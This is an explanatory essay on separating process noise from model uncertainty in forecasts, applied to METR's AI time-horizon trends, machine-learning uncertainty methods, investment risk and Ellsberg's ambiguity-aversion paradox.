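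The conclusion also holds at a higher standard of reliability, though the dates change. For a system that completes 80% of randomly chosen 125-year tasks, Moss's mean dates range from December 2030 to August 2034, and 65% of the variance is between curves. The present level of the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss puts 80% horizons at about a tenth of METR's figures, because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice METR's.

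METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted systems from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a linear trend or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. A METR researcher told Moss that the accelerating curves would probably fit the early systems badly. Moss then added those systems, which brought the four scores even closer together but revealed a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fitted well.

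A kink suggests a fifth possibility, that the growth rate is constant between occasional jumps. Change-point methods could estimate such a rate. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 would fit the original chart better than a straight line, but did not try it.

All these dates are also old for this field. The newest system in Moss's main analysis was GPT-5.2, and METR has since measured several stronger ones. The November doubling time of 3.6 months falls just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. An accelerating curve would produce such a drop, but so would a single jump in the growth rate or a change in the mix of tasks. Moss also warned that the intervals were too narrow, because the analysis treated the human times as exact.

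### Can theory choose the curve?

For stock returns, economic theory supplied priors where the data were weak. For AI, the main theoretical reason to expect acceleration is that AI systems now do some of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

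In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough. The recent speed-up is evidence that a shortage of computing power would not cancel the benefit of extra labour from the start, but Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that an explosion in capabilities will follow.

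*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 rather than accelerate. It attributed the tenfold annual growth to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. This spending could no longer rise so quickly once it took up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

A one-off jump is also plausible. In a forum comment, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that it fitted quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A forecaster who treats the jump as part of a smooth acceleration would expect the acceleration to continue.

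### A measuring scale that may bend

An accelerating trend in horizons need not mean that ability is accelerating. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly did, but that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. A system that could do the shorter tasks in this range could therefore soon do the longer ones too. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

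Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those in the suite. Even if ability grew at a constant pace, horizons would shoot up where difficulty rose little with task length and stall where it rose steeply. A forecast of a 125-year horizon extends the scale thousands of times beyond the longest task in the data.

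One remedy is to plot the estimated abilities instead of the horizons. This makes little difference for past systems, because the abilities estimated by Nguyen and Fithian, suitably rescaled, almost match METR's horizons, but the two could diverge for future systems. The abilities have no natural unit, though, so it is hard to say what a given rise would mean in practice.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that people nearly always split a year-long software project into smaller pieces. If AI systems could do the same, reliably completing 80-hour tasks might be enough for projects of any size, and the time horizon would jump. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

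The growth rate also depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Data on everyday work suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For 1 September 2026, extrapolating METR's scale gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the OpenAI data imply about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The 26.7 hours is converted from a general index of benchmark scores rather than measured directly, and Naam acknowledges objections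 to that index. Still, a 133-fold gap is far too large for the choice of success-rate curve to explain. A forecast about office work needs a trend measured on office work, but those data so far cover only months.

### A forecast overtaken in five weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued. The forecast's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

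METR first published a time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and a correction to its method on 3 March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If the forecast was roughly lognormal, it gave that outcome about a 1% chance.

Uncertainty about the growth rate alone could have justified a wider range. Starting from five hours, the time horizon would reach 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and 50 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Fifty hours is already above Cotra's 80th percentile. Allowing for further acceleration would have widened the range even more.

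Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because its interval was huge, and based the revision more on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and AI systems elsewhere had written a C compiler and ported a large game. Yet the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to Cotra's original median. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the newer tasks are harder, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better. It does mean that changing the test can affect the result as much as most of a year's progress.

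### Waiting for the curves to separate

If the linear and quadratic curves started from the same horizon in January 2026 and each passed through Moss's mean dates, the quadratic curve would be about twice as high by the end of 2026. That difference is no larger than the usual error in a single horizon, and averaging across systems doesn't remove the errors they share. By the end of 2027, the quadratic curve would be about six times as high, and the difference should be visible if METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

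Moss's dates suggest a similar timetable. The chance of a one-month horizon before March 2028 is about 2.5% on the linear curve and about 80% on the quadratic curve, so reaching it by then would be strong evidence of acceleration. If it still hadn't happened by October 2028, that would be evidence against the quadratic curve.

The necessary measurements become harder as horizons grow. Timing one person on a month-long task takes a month of skilled work, and METR needs many such tasks. METR had already warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous suite. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify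 tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two more years may not bring an answer for hard-to-verify tasks.

Waiting also does the most harm if growth is quadratic, which is the case the data are meant to detect. A verdict in March 2028 would then come 21 months before the mean date for a 125-year horizon, compared with 52 months if growth is linear. A government that needs three years to set up a safeguard, and wants it ready by the mean date, should start in December 2026 if growth is quadratic but could wait until July 2029 if it is linear.

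Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start a campaign for slowing AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation puts AI systems less than a year from improving themselves without human help, that this would quite likely kill everyone, and that society could still choose to stop the companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. But if the harm is that large and permanent, even a modest chance that the faster curves are right is enough to justify acting.

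Naam wants forecasters to rely on data from real work, and the companies to publish much more of it. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding requires much more work. Neither objection depends on preferring the linear curve to the quadratic one. Naam objects that the charts measure the wrong tasks, so a longer series of the same measurements would not answer his objection.

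Some of the missing evidence already exists. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers to speed up. Publishing this data would not require more years of observation, though it might not settle the matter. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain. But a government could require disclosure now and reverse the requirement later with little harm, whichever curve turns out to be right. A long halt to training is harder to justify on the same evidence, because some of the benefits lost in the meantime could not be recovered. Mowshowitz argues for a halt because of the opposite risk, that nobody could undo building the systems.

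## Whether the split is real and whether a decision needs it

Some critics of the division between process noise and model risk argue that nothing in the world determines where one ends and the other begins. Others argue that someone making a decision can ignore the division.

### When noise turns into model risk

If the growing quantity in the running example (σ = 0.10, twenty years on record) is a bird population, a biologist might find that winter temperature explains 60% of the variance of the shocks. For anyone who knows the temperature, the noise variance is then 0.004 a year instead of 0.010. But the biologist must estimate the effect of temperature as well as μ from the same twenty years. After a winter whose temperature is one standard deviation from the average, the parameter variance is 2 × 0.004/20, or 0.0004, and its share of the total variance is 9% instead of 5%, even though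 the birds are the same.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two groups of data points that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. They say that extra variables generally lower the aleatoric part and raise the epistemic part, because a larger model needs more data. In the bird example, the aleatoric share fell and the epistemic share rose, but the parameter variance itself fell slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0004. It would have risen if temperature had explained less than half the variance.

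*Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?*, a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, holds that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are unambiguous concepts only "within the confines of a model of analysis". *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes a little further and treats the boundary between them as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining.

Even a coin toss is random only to someone who can't measure the throw. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, describes a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or reading from a source of random numbers. A person who can't see the code is equally unsure of the output in both cases. Fowlie follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that probability only expresses belief and does not exist as a thing in the world.

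The split need not be arbitrary. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what more observations of the same kind cannot reduce, but accepts that new kinds of measurement might. Once the biologist has decided what to record, an estimate of σ² can be right or wrong.

The split also doesn't require a hidden parameter. Growth in each future year contains the same unknown μ, so the forecaster's beliefs give any two years a covariance of v and each year a variance of σ² + v. De Finetti proved that anyone who thinks the order of a long series of outcomes makes no difference must reason as though an unknown long-run frequency governed them. A person who rejects objective chance can therefore still use v to measure how far one year's growth should change expectations about the next.

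Moving the line may also do little to improve a long forecast. Nobody knows the temperature ten winters ahead, so the forecast must again include the full noise of 0.010 a year. The discovery would still help to estimate μ if the biologist had a long temperature record, because the record would show which of the twenty winters were unusual. With a long enough record, v would fall from 0.0005 to about 0.0002.

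### Reducible by which data, and for which decision?

Calling uncertainty "reducible" doesn't specify what would reduce it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) address this by starting from a decision and defining uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. If the task is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic, the expected loss is the entropy.

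The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower this loss on average. It depends on how the data are gathered and how the forecaster learns from them. Letting the amount of data grow without limit divides the loss completely into this reducible part and an irreducible part, which is the loss that would remain.

With squared error and an unlimited number of growth figures, this definition gives back v and σ². With an accept-or-reject decision, the reducible part is the value of learning μ exactly. That value can be small even when model risk makes up a large share of the variance, as the investment examples showed. The amount of reducible uncertainty therefore depends on what the forecast is for.

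Bickford Smith and colleagues want this approach to replace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which they think carry too many meanings. Researchers use "aleatoric" for four things that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average noise in a fitted model, and the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) similarly finds that popular definitions contradict one another.

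Nobody has unlimited data, so the usual estimates rely on the model's predictions of future data. Those predictions can be badly wrong when the record is short. Suppose the true σ² is 0.01 and the forecaster has five periods of growth. About one in ten such records has a sample variance of 0.0027 or less. At 0.0027, the formulas for an unknown σ² give a noise term of 0.0054 and a parameter term of 0.0011. The forecaster expects more data to reduce the forecast variance from 0.0065 to 0.0054, but it would rise to 0.0100.

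Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind in simulations simple enough to calculate exactly. They fitted models to between 1 and 1,000 observations and compared the standard information-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty with how far unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty. The match was often poor with few observations and improved with more. The estimate was closer to how much one would learn about the parameters from the next observation. This may explain why the estimate is useful for choosing what data to collect, even though it is a poor guide to how far the uncertainty will eventually fall.

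### A defence of the distinction, and some tests

According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues defend the distinction by attributing its alleged failures to flaws in particular mathematical frameworks rather than to the distinction itself.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction is worth keeping in practice because people can often delay or refuse a decision. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, one forecaster is certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while another estimates it at 20% but has little data. Only the second has much to gain from looking at more data before announcing a forecast.

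The defence is sound for the concept, since the bird example has a definite answer once the biologist has fixed the model and the records. But each method still has to be judged separately, and recent tests are not encouraging. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how well fourteen methods identify regret, the extra error in a forecast compared with the best forecast possible if the true probabilities were known. For the growth model with squared error, regret is the squared error in the estimate of μ, and its expected value is v.

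Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for ordinary data. Paplhám and colleagues used sets of images that many people had each labelled, and took the spread of the labels as the noise. They then ranked the methods on this task and on other common test tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next. Some methods came near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Each ranking changed little when they repeated the test with different random seeds, so luck does not explain the disagreement.

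They also showed that even a perfect method could not be best at every task. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how much more probable an input is among unfamiliar data than among familiar data, and not on the loss from a wrong prediction. The best score for choosing new examples depends on how each one would improve all the other predictions. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meant to support.

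The benchmark of nineteen methods described earlier found that estimates of noise and model risk rose and fell together, which suggested that the methods were not separating them. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too, because a system tends to make most of its mistakes on ambiguous images. They also cite evidence against the methods from Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many datasets from a known process. The methods tested in that study captured only part of the variation among the trained models and none of the error that the models shared.

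Alamri and colleagues split a model's expected loss into the average noise, the disagreement between versions of the model, and the gap between the model and reality. The shared error is part of that gap. A forecaster can calculate the noise and the disagreement from the model alone, but calculating the gap generally requires knowing the truth. A small reported model risk therefore doesn't mean the model is close to reality.

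### Noise without chance, and model risk without ignorance

The label on a variance term can be wrong in either direction. The simulations in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* are deterministic, so the fitted "noise" is really model error. If repeated runs of the same design gave different answers, the same term could represent real randomness. The formula is the same in both cases, but an engineer who knows how the data arose can tell them apart.

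More training runs may not remove this error if the network cannot reproduce every feature of the simulation. But for any one car design, the engineer can remove it by running the full simulation. The paper therefore includes this error when calculating forecast ranges and excludes it when choosing which simulations to add to the training data.

Filipović and Pasricha (2022) illustrate the opposite problem in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression*. They predicted monthly returns on individual US stocks from 94 company characteristics and tested the predictions on data from 1987 to 2016. On average, they attributed 59.9 percentage points of annualised volatility to model risk and 3.5 points to noise, which makes model risk more than 99% of the variance. Pastor and Stambaugh, by contrast, attributed about nine-tenths of the whole market's one-year variance to noise.

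The difference is partly because the 59.9 points measure uncertainty about a single stock's expected return over the next month, and include disagreement among 95 models, each fitted to a different month. If small companies happen to do badly one March, the model for that month will predict low returns for small companies. The gap between the March and April models then counts as doubt about how returns depend on company size, even if the low returns in March were bad luck.

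Other results in the paper make it hard to believe that better knowledge could remove 99% of the variance. The predictions explained only 0.78% of the variation in returns outside the training data. When Filipović and Pasricha were choosing their method, models using the latest 96 months also predicted better than models using the whole record. Forecast errors divided by their predicted size had a variance close to one, so the total variance was about right, but as with the wind turbine, outcomes could not confirm how that total was split.

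The estimates were still useful. Filipović and Pasricha sorted stocks into ten groups by predicted return and weighted the stocks in each group to minimise the estimated model uncertainty. The model explained 13.4% of the variation in these portfolios' returns, compared with 8.0% for equally weighted portfolios. The estimate probably includes shocks that many stocks share, so minimising it reduces risk whether or not it should be called model uncertainty.

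### One choice and no further data

The split makes no difference to an expected-utility maximiser who has a single choice to make and will learn nothing more beforehand. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and u(a, Y) the utility. The expected utility of the action is:

E[u(a, Y)] = ∫ [∫ u(a, y) p(y | θ) dy] p(θ) dθ

The inner integral is the expected utility if the parameters are θ, and the outer one averages over beliefs about θ. Changing the order of the two averages gives:

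E[u(a, Y)] = ∫ u(a, y) [∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ] dy = ∫ u(a, y) p(y) dy

Here p(y) is the predictive distribution, and θ no longer appears. Two people with the same predictive distribution and the same utility will rank every action in the same order, even if one attributes all the variance to noise and the other most of it to the model. Simeone (2026) reaches the same result for an agent that learns from data in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. The argument assumes that utility depends on the outcome and not directly on θ.

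The forecast should still include v. In the extinction example, treating the estimate of μ as exact gave a 0.14% risk over 100 years, while averaging over beliefs about μ gave 7%. A manager making one irreversible decision needs the 7% figure, but doesn't need it broken down by source.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the point with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has an unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both have a one-half chance of landing heads on the next toss, so someone betting on that toss should treat them alike.

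With two tosses, the coins are no longer equivalent. The chance of two heads is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one. After a first head, the chance of another is 1/2 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the unknown one. If someone can watch the first toss and then bet on either side of the second at even odds, their best average gain is zero with the fair coin and a third of their stake with the unknown one. This is why the value of information in the investment example depended on v, not on the total variance.

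Handing a case to someone better informed is another way of getting data before a decision. Paplhám and colleagues work out which cases an automatic system should refuse. To minimize errors among the cases it keeps, it should refuse those with the highest total uncertainty. To avoid errors that a fully informed judge would not make, it should refuse those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. When both kinds of error are limited, the best rule uses a weighted sum of epistemic uncertainty and noise, with at least as much weight on epistemic uncertainty.

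### Many stakes on the same growth rate

A person who makes many bets at once also needs to know the split, even if no more data will arrive. Suppose an investor divides their money equally among N projects, all with the same unknown μ but with independent shocks. The shocks partly cancel, but the error in μ does not, so:

Var(average gain) = v + σ²/N

This is the formula for the average growth rate over k periods, with projects in place of periods. The table applies it to the familiar and new markets from the investment example, where each project has an expected gain of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01. The table also gives the value of each set of projects to a cautious investor, who subtracts 2.5 times the variance from the expected gain.

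| Projects | Variance, familiar market | Variance, new market | Value, familiar market | Value, new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | −0.0150 | −0.0150 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | −0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0051 | 0.0073 | −0.0026 |
| No limit | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | −0.0025 |

The investor should turn down a single project in either market. If offered ten projects, they should accept them in the familiar market but still refuse them in the new one. However many projects they buy in one market, the average is at least as risky as the average of ten independent projects if the market is familiar, or of two if it is new.

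Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums. Selling more policies evens out good and bad luck among policyholders, but if the insurer has underestimated the accident rate for everyone, each new policy adds to the loss.

Some process noise is also shared. A recession hits many projects at once, and a hard winter hits many bird populations, so neither averages out in the year it happens. Conversely, if each project had its own independent μ, errors in the estimates would average out as readily as independent shocks. An agency protecting many species should therefore ask whether its errors are separate, as they may be when each species has its own counts, or shared, as they are when every forecast uses the same faulty growth law.

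How much it helps to wait for data or hold many stakes depends on how the outcomes are related. An expected-utility maximiser who had a complete joint probability distribution over the relevant outcomes would not need the terms "noise" and "model risk". In practice, few people could write down such a distribution without using something like μ, σ² and v.

### Ellsberg's urn

Some people care about the split even for a single bet. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

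No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely. The second pair of bets adds yellow to each side, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely. People who choose this way seem to be avoiding unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. According to Ellsberg, some of them kept to their choices after thinking through the contradiction, including Leonard Savage, even though these choices broke Savage's own axioms for rational choice.

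In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model of such choices that uses the same two layers as the variance formula. The person first works out the expected utility of an action for each possible θ, then applies a function φ to each result, and only then averages over beliefs about θ:

value of a = E[φ(E[u(a, Y) | θ])]

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility and the split doesn't affect the decision. If φ is concave, like a square root, the person dislikes having an expected utility that depends on an unknown θ. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes ambiguity in this model as uncertainty over which distribution from a known family applies. In growth forecasting, that is parameter uncertainty.

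Suppose the prize is £90, and the bettor thinks the 60 other balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. For simplicity, let utility equal money and let φ be the square root. The last column of the table converts the value back into pounds by squaring it.

| Bet | Expected prize if the 60 are black | Expected prize if the 60 are yellow | Plain average | Value with ambiguity aversion |
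|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £30 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Black | £60 | £0 | £30 | £15 |
| Red or yellow | £30 | £90 | £60 | £56 |
| Black or yellow | £60 | £60 | £60 | £60 |

The bettor makes both of Ellsberg's choices. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent in each pair.

The same approach can put separate prices on noise and model risk. Suppose an investor would value a project at μ − γσ²/2 if μ were known, which is exact for normal shocks and an exponential utility function. With an exponential form for φ as well, the value becomes:

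m − γσ²/2 − ηv/2

An expected-utility maximiser has η equal to γ, so only the sum of σ² and v affects the decision. An ambiguity-averse investor has η greater than γ, so the split between σ² and v matters too. With γ at 1 and η at 5, a single project is worth 0.003 in the familiar market and −0.005 in the new one, although the forecasts are identical.

Simeone describes a stricter rule, which is to choose the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in a plausible set. The set shrinks as data arrive. If a third of 100 draws with replacement from the urn had been black, Simeone's formula would put the chance of black within 0.15 of one-third, with at least 95% confidence. A bettor using this rule would then value the £90 bet on black at about £17. After 10,000 draws with the same proportion, the value would be about £29.

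Someone can be cautious in this way without disliking unknown odds. Simeone points out that when someone estimates an action's average result directly from a large sample, the true average is lower than the estimate about half the time. The true average rarely falls below the worst-case figure.

### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

Bayesians object that ambiguity aversion can lead people to make plainly bad choices. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that an ambiguity-averse person could escape the unknown odds by tossing a fair coin to choose between black and yellow, because the bet then wins with probability one-third whatever is in the urn. In the example, the toss raises the value of the bet from £15 to £30, though it gives no information about the balls.

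A more serious objection is that the bettor may pay to avoid learning something. Suppose they have chosen "black or yellow", and will hear whether the ball is yellow before having a chance to switch to "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the 60 balls are black from one-half to three-quarters. "Black or yellow" now pays only on black and is worth £34, while "red or yellow" pays only on red and is worth £42. The bettor therefore switches to a bet that was worth £56 at the start, when "black or yellow" was worth £60. Foreseeing this, they would pay up to £4 not to hear the news. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid information that they could ignore.

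Defenders of ambiguity aversion have answers to both objections. Raiffa's coin works only for someone who can take either side of a bet. A firm can build a factory but usually has no way to profit if the factory would have failed, so it can't cancel its doubt about μ by tossing a coin. The bettor could avoid the loss from learning by committing to the original plan. Some theorists have also proposed updating rules that keep to the plan, but these rules make today's choice depend on bets that are no longer open.

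The more basic reply is that a forecaster may have no good reason for an exact probability. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued in 2009 that admitting this can be more rational than inventing a number. Their argument has little force for a coin tossed thousands of times or for σ² in daily share prices, but much more for the weights on rival growth laws for AI time horizons, which were set equal for convenience, with little support from the data. But a forecaster can still use expected utility with arbitrary weights by trying several sets and checking whether the best action changes.

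Ambiguity aversion matters less as data accumulate, because v shrinks while σ² does not. In the new market, one result from a similar project would halve v to 0.0025. If the estimate of μ stayed at 0.01, the investor who had refused the project at −0.005 would then value it at about 0.001.
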